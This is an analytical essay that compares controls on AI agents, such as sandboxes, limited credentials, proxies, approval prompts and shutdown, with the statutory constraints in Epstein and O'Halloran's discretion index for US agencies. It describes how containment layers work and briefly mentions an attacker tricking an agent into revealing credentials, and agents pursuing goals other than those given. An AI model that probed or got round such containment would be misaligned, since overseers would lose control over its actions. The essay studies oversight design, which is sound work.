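# Controls on AI agents that have no counterpart among the statutory constraints on agencies

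## How political scientists measure the constraints on an agency

Delegation means handing over a task along with the authority to carry it out. The principal is whoever delegates, which may be a legislature, a firm or a single user of a computer program. Principals delegate because they lack the time or expertise to do the work themselves, and they usually attach conditions. When the United States Congress lets an agency (a government body that acts under authority delegated by statute) set pollution standards, it may also require the agency to hold hearings, report back, or stop after five years. Discretion is the freedom to decide that remains once all such conditions apply.

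Political scientists can measure how much room a law leaves an agency to act. In *Delegating Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) did this for 257 major American laws by recording how much authority each law delegated and which of fourteen kinds of constraint it imposed.

People now also delegate to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. An agent might search the web, write and run code, or send messages on a user's behalf. Some of the conditions people put on AI agents, such as spending caps and deadlines, resemble those in statutes, but others do not. A firm can confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can read, change or contact. It can also use a second AI system to monitor the agent, pause the agent in the middle of a task, or copy, restart and retrain it. None of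 these controls appears by name among the fourteen kinds of constraint on the list. Perhaps the list is too short, perhaps the controls belong under its existing headings, or perhaps counting kinds of constraint is the wrong way to measure them. Deciding among these possibilities requires knowing how the list was made and how its makers used it.

### Why legislatures delegate with conditions

Epstein and O'Halloran open their book with the closing of American military bases, which shows why Congress can find it hard either to make a decision itself or to delegate it. After the Vietnam War the government closed nearly five hundred bases, and many members of Congress suspected that politics had guided the choice, since most of the losses fell on Democratic districts. Congress retaliated in 1976 by requiring a full environmental impact statement before any closure, and no base closed for the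 next twelve years. By the late 1980s the Cold War was easing, the budget was tight, and closures promised savings of $2 to $5 billion a year. But Congress would have struggled to write the list of closures itself, because a member whose base was on it could rally every colleague who feared being next. The Democratic majority also did not trust a Republican Defense Department to write the list.

In 1988 Congress asked an independent commission to choose which military bases to close, and set rules for the process. The secretary of defense chose the twelve members in consultation with Congress. No more than half of the staff could have previously worked for the Defense Department. Each closure had to pay for itself within six years. The secretary then had fifteen days to accept or reject the whole list without changes, and Congress had forty-five working days to vote it down on the same terms.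 The commission recommended 86 closures and 54 realignments, and a motion to block them failed overwhelmingly in the House.

Epstein and O'Halloran compare Congress's choice between making policy itself and delegating it to the executive to a firm's choice between making a part and buying it. When Congress makes policy itself, gathering information takes time and staff, two chambers have to agree, and members trade votes for one another's pet projects. Officials given the task may pursue their own policy goals or a bigger budget. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that legislators weigh these drawbacks more by their effect on votes at the next election than by their effect on the quality of the policy.

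Congress delegates airline safety to a regulator but writes tax law in great detail. It delegates airline safety because the work requires technical knowledge, failures are easy to see, and the regulator wants much the same thing as Congress. Politicians also get no credit for safe flights but risk blame after a crash. Tax law lets legislators give breaks to well-organised groups, a benefit they would hate to lose, so they keep control of the details. Of the 136 major provisions in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, three delegated substantive authority to the executive.

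When Congress delegates, it risks bureaucratic drift, in which an agency moves policy away from what the lawmakers intended, to a point where the House, the Senate and the President can no longer agree to move it back. Congress can guard against drift by setting the agency's procedures in advance or by relying on ongoing checks such as hearings, budget reviews and lawsuits. It can also narrow the range of permissible results, for example by letting an agency set farm price supports only between sixty and ninety percent of a benchmark price. At the limit, Congress specifies the result in the statute and leaves the agency no discretion.

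It is hard to tell how well Congress controls agencies from how often it punishes them. For a long time, many scholars concluded that Congress had lost control because it rarely cut an agency's budget or rejected a nominee. In the early 1980s, the political scientists Barry Weingast and Mark Moran pointed out that Congress would also have no need to punish agencies if they feared punishment enough to always comply. Counting the conditions in the text of a law avoids part of this problem, because the conditions are there whether or not anyone invokes them, but the count doesn't show whether they constrain the agency in practice.

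### The index, step by step

*The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999), a law review article from the same year as the book, gives the fullest short account of the scoring. Epstein and O'Halloran took their sample from a list of important laws that the political scientist David Mayhew had compiled to learn whether Congress passes fewer of them when different parties control the branches of government. Mayhew's list held 267 enactments from 1947 to 1990. It combined laws that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had singled out in their year-end roundups with laws that historians and other observers later judged to be of lasting importance. Epstein and O'Halloran added the important laws of 1991 and 1992 and removed treaties, constitutional amendments and laws whose summaries were too thin, which left 257.

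For each law they turned to the summary in *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that reports on Congress, and counted the major provisions. The average law had about 45 of them; the shortest had one and the longest 674. Next they counted how many of those provisions gave the executive discretionary authority, on average between eleven and twelve. The delegation ratio, r, is the second number over the first:

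r = provisions that delegate authority to the executive ÷ all major provisions

They then went through the same summaries a second time, looking for constraints. Here they did not count instances. For each of fourteen categories they recorded only whether the law contained at least one example, so that a law with a single reporting duty and a law with twenty score alike. The constraint ratio, f, is the share of the list that turns up:

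f = constraint categories found in the law ÷ 14

The table gives the fourteen statutory categories, ordered by how many of the 257 laws contained each.

| Statutory category | What the coder looks for | Share of laws |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking requirements | The law prescribes how the agency must make rules or decide cases, beyond the general statute on procedure | 79% |
| Reporting requirements | The agency must make specific reports in connection with its rulemaking | 55% |
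| Time limits | The delegated authority expires after a fixed period | 50% |
| Spending limits | The law caps what the agency may allocate to an activity, as a sum or by formula | 50% |
| Exemptions | A group, product or interest escapes some part of the regulation for a given period | 46% |
| Appointment power limits | The law restricts executive appointments beyond the need for Senate consent | 32% |
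| Consultation requirements | The agency must consult some other public or private body before it acts | 29% |
| Appeals procedures | People whom a decision harms can appeal against it under the act | 26% |
| Compensations | A group, industry or state receives extra time or a concession for its costs | 16% |
| Legislative veto | Congress alone can strike down a regulation after the agency has made it | 13% |
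| Legislative action required | The agency’s decision takes effect only if Congress approves it | 12% |
| Public hearings | The law explicitly requires them | 12% |
| Executive action required | The agency’s decision takes effect only if the President or another agency approves it | 11% |
| Direct oversight | The law sets up a review of the agency’s activities by an outsider, such as an audit by the General Accounting Office | 7% |

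Exemptions and compensations are constraints because they take certain people or certain costs out of the agency's control. The 7% for direct oversight covers only review procedures that the coders found in the act itself. It is not the share of agencies that outsiders reviewed, since congressional committees can hold hearings on an agency whether or not a particular act provides for them.

The last step combines the two ratios into the discretion index, d:

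d = r − r × f

Constraints take away a share of the authority a law delegates. A law that delegates in every provision and imposes no constraints scores 1, and a law that delegates nothing scores 0 however many procedures it contains. Epstein and O'Halloran multiply f by r before subtracting for two practical reasons. The result never falls below zero, and delegation and constraint end up in the same units. If f were simply subtracted from r, a law with r at 0.1 and f at 0.5 would score minus 0.4, and negative discretion has no clear meaning.

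A 1997 manuscript of the study uses the Trade Agreements Act of 1979 as its worked example. The act had 59 major provisions, of which 24 delegated authority to the executive, so r is 24 ÷ 59, or about 0.41. It contained seven of the fourteen categories of constraint, so f is 0.5. Subtracting half of r leaves d at about 0.205 (0.203 if r is not rounded first), slightly above the average of 0.18 for the whole sample.

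If the trade act had contained an eighth kind of constraint, f would have risen to 8 ÷ 14 and d would have dropped to about 0.17. Each category lowers d by the same amount, one fourteenth of r, whether it is a duty to file a report or a rule that nothing takes effect until Congress approves. The authors defended equal weights on statistical grounds, but most readers will feel some discomfort at weighting those two equally. This matters for what follows because some controls on AI agents are much more forceful than a reporting duty.

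The notation in the published article can be confusing. Its formula is d = r − c, where c already includes the multiplication by r, but the 31% it reports as the average constraint ratio is the plain fraction f. This can be checked from the table, where the fourteen shares add up to about 4.4 categories per law, or 31% of fourteen. No law in the sample contained all fourteen categories. The highest constraint ratio, 85%, corresponds to twelve.

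### What the scores revealed, and how far to trust them

Epstein and O'Halloran built the index to settle an argument about whether courts should enforce the nondelegation doctrine. Under this doctrine of American constitutional law, Congress may not give away its lawmaking power without at least an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives it. Courts rarely enforce it. Critics such as the law professor David Schoenbrod wanted them to, arguing that Congress dodges hard choices by leaving them to unelected officials. Epstein and O'Halloran reasoned that if the critics were right, the typical major law should have a high r and a low f.

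It did not. The average law delegated authority in 28% of its major provisions. Only nine laws had a discretion score above 0.5, while twenty-five delegated nothing whatever. Laws that delegated more also tended to carry more kinds of constraint. One can infer this from the averages: if r and f were unrelated, the mean score would be close to 0.284 × 0.69, or 0.196, and the actual mean is lower, at 0.183. (Some of the gap may come from the laws that delegated nothing and so had little to constrain.)

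The ranking of individual laws is mostly what a student of Congress would expect. Tax acts, Social Security increases and minimum-wage laws rank near the bottom. The act that created NASA, several health and environmental laws, and a 1969 amendment to the military draft rank near the top, with the draft amendment scoring a perfect 1. The Health Research Facilities Amendments of 1965 score 0.93, which is what a law gets when every provision delegates and it contains a single category of constraint.

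The authors theorized that legislators delegate more to people who share their aims and on subjects that are hard to master, and the index also varied as this theory predicted. In their regressions, laws passed when the party opposing the President controlled at least one chamber of Congress scored about 0.04 lower, more than a fifth of the average score. Laws from committees that held more hearings, which the authors used as a stand-in for technical complexity, scored higher. So did laws from committees whose members' views were far from those of their party as a whole, where Congress had reason to distrust its own specialists.

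The trend over time is the best argument for counting constraints. Average discretion was high in the 1960s and low in the 1980s, and it drifted downward over the whole period. The share of provisions that delegated authority (r) stayed roughly level while the number of constraints rose, so r alone would show almost none of the decline.

These are decent reasons to think the index tracks something real across a large number of laws, but weaker reasons to trust the score of any one law. Each major provision counts once, so a clause that lets an agency decide what the "best" pollution technology is, as the Clean Air Act of 1970 let the Environmental Protection Agency do, weighs no more than a much narrower grant of authority. If Congress tends to delegate in the provisions that matter most, an average of 0.18 understates how much authority it gives away, which would strengthen the case against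 delegation. Short laws also get extreme scores easily. The act that made Martin Luther King's birthday a holiday scores zero because its one major provision delegated nothing. The coders also worked from summaries in *Congressional Quarterly*, so they missed any constraint too small for the summaries to mention.

The index also leaves out constraints from outside the act, because d measures only statutory discretion, the freedom that the text of one law leaves an agency. Courts can overturn decisions under general administrative law, Presidents appoint and remove officials, and committees threaten budgets. An agency with a score of 0.5 may have very little freedom in practice if a hostile committee controls its money.

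### Where the fourteen categories came from

Epstein and O’Halloran compiled the list by search rather than from a theory of control. They describe looking first through the scholarly writing on how Congress oversees agencies and then through the laws in their own sample. The writing included Joel Aberbach’s book on congressional oversight, textbooks of administrative law, O’Halloran’s earlier study of trade policy, and two articles in which Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Weingast had argued that procedures are a means of political control. Epstein and O’Halloran then added constraints from the laws that the scholars had missed, and their 1997 manuscript calls the list “not exhaustive”.

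They also counted only what a law added to the rules that already bind agencies. Those rules are mostly in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the federal statute that governs how agencies make regulations and decide cases. A duty that an agency already had under that act earned no point under rulemaking requirements, and the ordinary need for Senate consent earned none under appointment limits. This makes sense for comparing American laws with one another, since they share the same background rules and counting those would only add a constant, but less sense for comparing an agency with something that has no such background. An agency with an f of zero is still bound by the Administrative Procedure Act, the courts and the Constitution, whereas an AI agent with an f of zero might have no constraints at all.

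A list compiled this way can include only devices that scholars had written about or that Congress had used in a major law between 1947 and 1992. If a kind of control is missing, the fair inference is that Congress did not use it on agencies, or used it too rarely for anyone to notice. Its absence does not show that the control fails to constrain, because the authors did not try, or need, to define constraints in general.

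Even for agencies, the categories fit imperfectly, as the base-closing commission shows. Some of its rules are easy to classify. The limit on former Defense Department staff restricts appointments, the secretary's talks with Congress over the members are a form of consultation, and the secretary's power to reject the list makes it subject to executive approval. Congress's power to vote the list down is harder to classify, because the legislative veto in the table is one that Congress can use alone, and the President could have vetoed a resolution against the closures. The rule that each closure must pay for itself within six years is harder still, since it restricts which decisions are acceptable and is neither a procedure nor a cap on spending. If a generous coder counted both rules and an equally careful one counted neither, their values of f would differ by two fourteenths.

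### From agencies to AI agents

The argument for applying this work to AI is that people who use AI agents can face the same problem as legislatures. A legislature delegates to people who know more about the work than legislators do and who may have different goals. Someone who delegates to an AI agent may likewise be unable to check every step and unsure whether the agent is pursuing the goal it was given or a similar one.

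Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, proposes drawing on administrative law for rules about when people who govern AI should hand that work to AI systems, which he expects them to do more and more. Administrative law scholars have spent decades studying the gap in knowledge ("information asymmetry") and the difference in aims ("preference divergence") between Congress and its agencies. Caputo argues that AI governance has the same two problems but lacks the tools to deal with them.

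Several of the tools Caputo would borrow closely resemble entries in the table. He would limit delegation to specific and limited purposes, under something like the intelligible principle, and some decisions, such as the use of autonomous AI in the military, may need to stay with humans or under their close direction. He would require AI systems to take and answer public comments, as agencies do when they propose a rule. He would also use procedure to make up for a lack of understanding. A court that cannot judge whether a chemical standard is right can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. Caputo thinks a duty to give reasons could provide a similar check on AI systems, or at least a partial guarantee.

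In his examples, an AI system might work out the level of capability at which a company must run a full safety evaluation, within clear guidance, while an accountable human accepts or rejects the number. Or it might decide where a company should send its red teams, the people who attack a system to find its faults, with human sign-off for any large shift. The statutes similarly delegate authority to agencies, require them to explain their decisions, and require approval for the most important ones.

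Caputo suggests that researchers might inspect an AI system's internal workings, or monitor the reasoning it writes out as it works, and so obtain a fuller guarantee than administrative law gets from human officials. He also notes that once people have found the fault in an algorithm, they can often correct it in ways that might not be possible with a human being. Reporting requirements and appeals procedures don't let Congress inspect or rewrite an official's thinking. If he is right, the principal of an AI agent has some means of control that Congress lacks, and a list drawn from statutes is most likely to omit these.

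The proposal is narrower than the uses others might want to make of it, because it concerns decisions about how to govern AI, and most AI agents make no such decisions. An agent that repairs a firm's software, for example, has no public to consult, and nobody's democratic rights depend on whether it holds a hearing. The problems of knowledge and divergent aims still apply to such an agent, but the concern with legitimacy, which explains a good part of administrative law, mostly does not. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and grants that administrative law does not fit the problems of AI governance in many areas, though he does not go through them. He also does not try to measure anything. He cites Epstein and O'Halloran's book for its account of why Congress creates agencies, but does not use the index in his argument.

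## Deciding whether a control has a statutory counterpart

The claim that a control on AI agents has "no counterpart" in the law on agencies can mean three different things. The control may be missing from Epstein and O'Halloran's fourteen categories. It may be missing from statutes altogether. Or it may be missing from everything that Congress, the President and the courts do to keep agencies in line. Each of these claims is stronger than the one before, and evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. (The distinction is the present author's own analysis, and so are the matches and verdicts below, except where a named work supplies them.)

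Some controls are in statutes but not on the list. In 1970 Congress moved the regulation of air pollution from the Public Health Service to the new Environmental Protection Agency. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) treats such allocations of authority as one of the main ways legislators steer policy, yet the move fits none of the fourteen categories. If a firm took a task from one AI agent and gave it to another, someone who checked only the list would wrongly conclude that this control has no statutory counterpart.

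Other controls bind agencies without coming from the statutes that delegate authority to them. Presidents themselves imposed the review of proposed regulations by an office within the White House budget office. The President's power to remove officials is another such control. For ninety years Congress could shield the heads of some expert agencies from dismissal, but the Supreme Court ended that in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) interprets the decision as part of a wider effort by the Court to put authority where the public can see who holds it.

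Showing that a control is missing from all political control of agencies is much harder, because a single example from an obscure part of government would refute the claim. Some controls are plausibly missing. For example, an engineer can do something close to returning an AI agent to an earlier state of mind, which nobody can do with an official. But a search through 257 major laws could not establish that a control is missing from all political control.

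The remedy depends on which claim is true. If a control is missing only from the list, a longer list might be enough. If Presidents or courts apply the control but statutes do not, the index was not meant to measure it for either agencies or AI agents. The case for a different kind of measure is strongest when nothing in government resembles the control.

### Five questions for comparing controls

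A counterpart is a constraint on agencies that does the same job as a control on AI agents by similar means. Five questions make "same job" and "similar means" more precise: what the control is for, what it does, who applies it, when it acts, and whether it forbids an action or makes the action unavailable.

Similar controls can serve different purposes. In their 1987 article, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that procedures steer an agency towards what the coalition behind a law wanted, without that coalition having to watch the agency or even know what it is doing. Their purpose is to keep officials loyal to a political bargain. Controls on AI agents often guard against incompetence instead. Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that human delegates often do harm through disloyalty, as when a chief executive puts his own interests ahead of the shareholders'. An AI agent often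 does harm because it cannot do the job, as when a customer service agent meets an unfamiliar question and gives out wrong information about company policy. Limiting what an agent can access helps against both problems, but threats and rewards help only against disloyalty.

Controls with the same purpose can also work in different ways. A reporting duty gives the principal information, a spending limit narrows the options, and an approval requirement gives somebody a veto. McCubbins and colleagues divide controls into "process", meaning the rules and standards for an agency's decisions, and "structure", meaning the allocation of resources and authority. By structure they mostly mean "veto gates", the points at which someone can block a policy. Caputo finds three recurring devices in the history of administrative law: shifting authority between bodies, requiring reasons on a written record,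 and forcing disclosure. All of these change the official's surroundings rather than the official.

Controls on agencies and AI agents can also differ in who applies them. Congress writes the constraints on agencies and leaves much of the enforcement to others. Courts hear challenges, and legislators rely on what McCubbins and colleagues call "fire alarms", looking into an agency only after the people a law should benefit complain that it has strayed. With AI agents, the person who delegates the task may not hold the controls at all. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes how one company trains the model, a host sets its standing instructions, a developer adds prompts and tools, and the user types a request. For safety reasons, the developer's instructions override the user's. A small firm that rents an AI agent may be its principal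 in every ordinary sense but still be unable to change the limits on it.

Open Casebook's *Who Controls Agency Discretion?*, a chapter of an online law textbook, separates control before an agency acts, chiefly through procedures, from control afterwards by Congress, the White House and the courts. This division is a little coarse, because the "after" group includes White House review of proposed regulations, which happens when the agency has made its decision but the regulation does not yet bind anyone. An AI agent is at the same stage when it has chosen a payment but not sent it, and that is a good time for a principal to intervene.

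Congress's particular reason to impose controls early is bureaucratic drift, which McCubbins and colleagues explain with a spatial model. In an example with invented numbers, the strictness of air pollution policy runs from 0 to 10. The House wants 2, the Senate 5 and the President 8. Each wants policy as close as possible to its own number, and each can block a new law. Policy starts at 0, and they agree on 3. The agency then enforces 5. The Senate now has exactly what it wants, and the President is better off than under the law he signed, so neither will agree to return to 3.

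Now suppose the agency enforces 9 instead. All three want something lower, but the President would rather keep 9 than accept anything below 7. The new law will land somewhere between 7 and 8, and the bargain at 3 is gone. Perfect monitoring would not have saved it, because the difficulty lies in getting three bodies to agree on a correction. (The model assumes that the game is played only once, and its makers note that repeated dealings complicate the result.)

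A firm that dislikes what its AI agent has done can order a correction without getting three veto holders to agree. Its reason for acting early is that some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a file that has no backup.

### Forbidding an action and making it unavailable

A golf course can post a sign forbidding golfers to drive their carts off the path, but golfers can still choose to disobey it. Some carts serve the same purpose by using GPS to make leaving the path impossible, an example that *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) takes from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword.

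Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, gives an influential account of this difference. He names four things that constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. By architecture he means the physical world as people find it, including the parts that people built. Walls prevent snooping, and a highway and train tracks between two neighbourhoods keep their residents apart. On the internet, software and hardware constrain people in the same way, for example by requiring a password to enter a site. Law typically threatens punishment after the fact, whereas architecture constrains people when they attempt the act.

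What happens when an agent ignores a control helps show which kind of control it is. If the action goes through and consequences follow, the control forbids the action, but if the attempt fails, the control makes the action unavailable.

By this test, most procedural constraints on agencies only forbid actions, even though they apply in advance. When Congress revised the Clean Air Act in 1977, it required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep a more detailed written record and to state the bases of its decisions more clearly. An agency that ignored such a duty could still publish its rule, and the rule might stand unless somebody sued and won. A control can therefore apply in advance without making an action unavailable.

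Law can also work through architecture. In Lessig's example, a government that wants less smoking can ban it, tax cigarettes, pay for advertisements against them, or change the cigarette itself by ordering manufacturers to reduce the nicotine. Congress constrains agencies in a way that is a little similar when it provides that an agency's decision takes effect only if Congress approves it. Without that approval, the decision has no legal force, but officials could still write to companies and demand compliance, and some companies might comply before a court stepped in.

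Software is also a less reliable barrier than a wall. *Regulation by Software* (2005), a law review note replying to Lessig, argues that software is a form of regulation in its own right. Software works by fixed rules, can be opaque to the people it constrains, is impossible to ignore, and is prone to sudden failure. A technical control on an AI agent therefore makes an action unavailable only while the software works.

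### Controls that do have counterparts

Five common controls on AI agents are close enough to a statutory category to set aside. In the table, a credential is a digital key such as a password or access token.

| Control on an AI agent | Statutory category | What they share | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget cap | Spending limits | A ceiling on what the delegate may spend | A payment system can refuse the excess on the spot |
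| Credential that expires | Time limits | Authority ends at a fixed time unless someone renews it | The period may be minutes, not years |
| Sign-off by another official | Executive action required | A decision has no effect until someone else approves it | Sign-off can apply to a single small action |
| Periodic reports | Reporting requirements | The delegate must account for its work | Software can record the work separately from the agent's own account |
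| Written decision rules | Rulemaking requirements | The principal prescribes how to reach decisions | Usually no court hears complaints that the agent broke the rules |

The statutory counterpart of a sign-off requirement depends on who must sign off. If it must be the principal who set the task, the closer category is "legislative action required", since Congress is an agency's principal.

A control and a statute can match even if they use different methods, as budget caps show. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a person who has authority to spend up to $100 on overnight delivery. If she spends $150, she may have to pay the extra $50 herself, but nothing prevented the purchase. An AI agent has no money of its own, so it can't repay the excess. A firm could write a $100 limit into the agent's instructions, which would forbid overspending but not prevent it, or give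 the agent an account that holds only $100, which would prevent it.

A budget cap limits spending whether it is written in the agent's instructions or enforced by a bank. It would be odd to say that only the cap in the instructions has a statutory counterpart. So the difference between forbidding an action and making it unavailable matters for how well a control works, but it doesn't by itself show that the control has no counterpart.

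### A borderline case: limited credentials and jurisdiction

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to process invoices. The agent's credentials give it access to the invoice folder and the payments queue, but not to payroll or the personnel files. The obvious comparison is with a statute that limits an agency's jurisdiction, meaning the subjects, people or territory it has authority over.

The purposes of limited credentials and jurisdiction overlap a good deal, since both keep a delegate to the work the principal handed over. Limited credentials also limit the damage from honest mistakes, because an agent that misreads its task cannot damage files it cannot open. Jurisdiction also divides work among agencies, and a firm with several AI agents might want a similar division.

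Credentials are less like a statute than they seem, because a statute sets limits by subject, such as air pollution, while credentials set them by system. The statute's limits apply wherever the relevant facts turn up. If an agent needs email to query an invoice, a credential for the whole mailbox also exposes messages about redundancies and legal disputes. If a supplier's bank details are in a database that the agent cannot open, it cannot do work that is plainly part of the task. A set of credentials can therefore be too broad and too narrow at once, and the firm may need written instructions to cover the gap.

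The limits are also set and applied differently. Congress defines an agency's jurisdiction, and courts decide disputed cases. Courts now give less weight to the agency's own reading of the law because the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to such readings in *Loper Bright* in 2024. For the invoice agent, an administrator at the firm or at the company that hosts the agent may set the permissions, and software applies them without interpreting anything.

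A credential check and a limit on jurisdiction differ most in timing and force. The credential check happens at every attempt, and a failed check blocks the action. The limit on jurisdiction binds an agency from the day the statute takes effect, but a court usually considers it only after the agency has acted and somebody has objected. An order outside the agency's jurisdiction may be void and still cost a company a good deal of money before a court rules on it.

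On balance, limited credentials have a statutory counterpart. Both controls serve the same purpose, and their means are similar in the most important respect, because each limits authority to a defined area. They differ mostly in how precise the boundary is and how quickly someone enforces it.

Limited credentials still have no category among the listed statutory constraints. Exemptions are the closest, but they only exclude some things from a regulation, whereas jurisdiction determines what the agency may regulate at all. Epstein and O'Halloran had little reason to list jurisdiction, since it is part of what Congress delegates, and a narrow jurisdiction may appear as fewer delegating provisions or not at all. Limited credentials therefore have a counterpart in statutes but not on the list, so having no counterpart on the list needs to be distinguished from having none in statutes.

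### Are the differences only of degree?

A sceptic could extend the same reasoning to every technical control. A lock makes entry harder and a fine makes it more expensive, and someone with enough determination or money can get past either. Lessig treats the "net regulation" of any behaviour as the sum of his four constraints, which suggests that they are comparable. Ződi and Bódig define technological control as measures that rule out violations or make them unfeasibly difficult, and difficulty is a matter of degree. They agree that law is changing in important ways but caution against exaggerating how conceptually new the change is.

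The scholars they discuss disagree about whether code that rules out a choice is still a norm. Mireille Hildebrandt regards it as a norm of a different, technological kind. Brownsword thinks it has stopped being a norm, since it leaves only what is possible and what is not. The dispute matters little for measuring discretion, because a choice that an agent cannot make is not part of its discretion, whether or not the code that removed it counts as a norm.

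Kolt gives a more practical reason to think the differences matter. He considers three conventional ways of controlling a human delegate: incentives, monitoring and enforcement. A share of the profits appeals to a manager's self-interest, but an AI agent has no comparable interest unless someone builds one in, and doing so could create the conflict with the principal that the incentive was meant to remove.

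Monitoring AI agents becomes expensive if they work at a speed and scale that people cannot match. Some work, such as running an online shop, is hard to judge even for someone who can see all of it, and the agent may do things that no one thought to watch for. Adding human supervisors only partly helps, because they have to check systems that are supposed to outperform them, and supervision uses up the labour that the agent was meant to save.

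In Kolt's account, enforcement also works poorly on AI agents. Fines, prison and disgrace deter people because people want to avoid them, which may not be true of an AI agent. The principal can still end the relationship by shutting the agent down, but in a high-stakes setting the shutdown itself may cause large losses.

Kolt's baseline is economics and the private law that governs employees, trustees and others who act for someone else, so his argument needs some adjustment before it applies to agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, does not receive a share of profits. The point about speed carries over best. Caputo describes a recent revision of the air quality standard for fine particles, which took three years to change one number and required processing 700,000 comments. That pace frustrates people who want cleaner air, but it gives everyone with an interest time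 to notice, object and hire a lawyer. Fire alarms, which rely on affected parties to complain, depend on this delay, whereas an AI agent could place a thousand orders before the first supplier complained.

This is a good argument, but it is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and Kolt says only that the conventional mechanisms "might not be effective". It also doesn't change the matches in the table, because a coder would still count a report that arrives too late to be useful. But if Kolt is right, the matching controls are less effective for an AI agent than for an agency. Principals would then have good reason to rely more on controls that work as fast as the agent does, or that don't need the agent to have anything to lose. Sandboxes are the clearest example.

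## Sandboxing an agent

A sandbox confines an AI agent to the files, sites and accounts that somebody has given it access to. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the aim as capping the "blast radius", meaning the damage a failure could do. Training and instructions instead make a failure less likely.

Developers have more reason to sandbox agents as the agents gain access to more systems. Anthropic says it now routinely gives its Claude models enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

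### The layers of a sandbox

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced sandboxing for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The sandbox has two boundaries. The first lets the agent change only the folders it needs. The second lets commands reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of approved sites. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both, because an agent with open network access could send out private files, and one with open file access could alter the system enough to get onto the network.

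Limits on file access can be fine-grained. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can open a folder for reading only, for reading and writing, or for everything except deletion. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex, the company's coding agent, can edit a project but not its version history or the agent's own settings. The code editor Zed does not let its agent request write access to the version history, because files there can start programs that run outside the sandbox.

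Passwords and other credentials are safest outside the sandbox, where an attacker who tricks the agent cannot make it reveal them. The cloud version of Claude Code, for example, can send finished work to a code-hosting site using a limited credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks that the agent is writing to the permitted branch (a separate line of changes to the code), attaches the real credential and forwards the request.

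Something also has to enforce these limits, and Anthropic uses three kinds of enclosure.

| Enclosure | How it works | Where Anthropic uses it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The computer's operating system blocks certain actions by the agent's commands | Claude Code, on a developer's computer | The user must judge requests to go beyond the limits |
| Container | Code runs in a walled-off space on a server, which lasts for one session | Code that Claude runs in its chat service | The agent cannot reach the user's own files |
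| Virtual machine | Software imitates a whole computer with its own operating system | Claude Cowork, on an office worker's computer | It starts slowly, and security software cannot see inside |

The choice depends partly on the user. A developer can usually tell what a command will do, but most office workers can't, so Anthropic argues that they need a boundary that does not depend on their judgement.

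The last layer replaces real services with imitations. Codex normally searches a stored index of the web that OpenAI maintains, not live pages. Anthropic advises people to run an unfamiliar outside tool on fake data first. A firm could go further and use an imitation payment system that accepts orders but moves no money, though someone has to build each imitation and keep it realistic.

### One task from start to finish

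Suppose a firm's invoicing program charges tax twice on some orders, and a developer gives the problem to Codex in the cloud. Codex copies the program into a container on OpenAI's servers. During setup, the container can use the internet and any passwords it needs to install the software the program depends on. Before the agent starts work, the system removes the passwords and, unless the developer has chosen otherwise, disconnects the internet.

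The agent can now read the code, rewrite it and run tests. If it deletes half the program, the firm loses little more than the cost of the run, because the original is kept outside the sandbox.

The agent produces a proposed set of changes. OpenAI advises developers to treat it like a colleague's proposal: read the differences from the old code, run targeted tests, and record why they accepted it. No customer's invoice changes until somebody accepts the new code and the firm puts it into use. The sandbox then stops protecting the firm, because the new code runs with all the authority of the invoicing program, which may include access to a customer database that the agent never saw. Somebody therefore has to catch any mistakes before the code goes into use.

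Agents on a user's own computer often have no such release step. Cowork and the local version of Codex work in the user's real folder, so each edit takes effect when the agent makes it. Version control, which keeps earlier versions of files, partly makes up for this. Codex's recommended settings let the agent write in a folder that has version control but only read in one that does not.

### Full isolation and approved contacts

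In the invoicing example, the agent is almost fully isolated while it works, because nothing it does reaches the outside world until someone releases the result. Full isolation suits a task whose materials can all be put inside the sandbox, but not one where the agent has to ask a supplier about a missing invoice.

For work like that, developers use partial isolation, in which the agent can contact approved destinations. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company does this when its own staff use Codex. The network rules allow destinations that the company expects Codex to need, block some others, and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators can set requirements that employees cannot override.

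An agent also works better if it knows the sandbox's limits, because a failed command may look the same whether the agent made a mistake or hit a limit. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, reports that agents in the code editor Cursor kept retrying blocked commands. The agents recovered from these failures much better after Cursor's developers changed the error messages to name the restriction and, in some cases, suggest asking for more access.

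### What sandboxes do to the number of approvals

Without a sandbox, a cautious coding agent has to ask for approval before almost every step that could do harm. People tire of this quickly. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a later figure of 97%. These high rates suggest that approving had become a habit, though they don't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

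An agent in a sandbox can do routine work without asking for permission. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that a third of requests on supported systems now run in the sandbox.

These figures come from companies describing their own products, and neither company explains how it made the comparison. They also count different things (requests in one case, stops in the other), so the gap between 84% and 40% does not show that one sandbox is better. Neither figure measures safety, since a sandbox that allowed everything would cut requests by 100%. It matters whether the 16 requests that remain out of every 100 are the ones that most need a person's attention, and whether people now read them, but the published figures don't show either.

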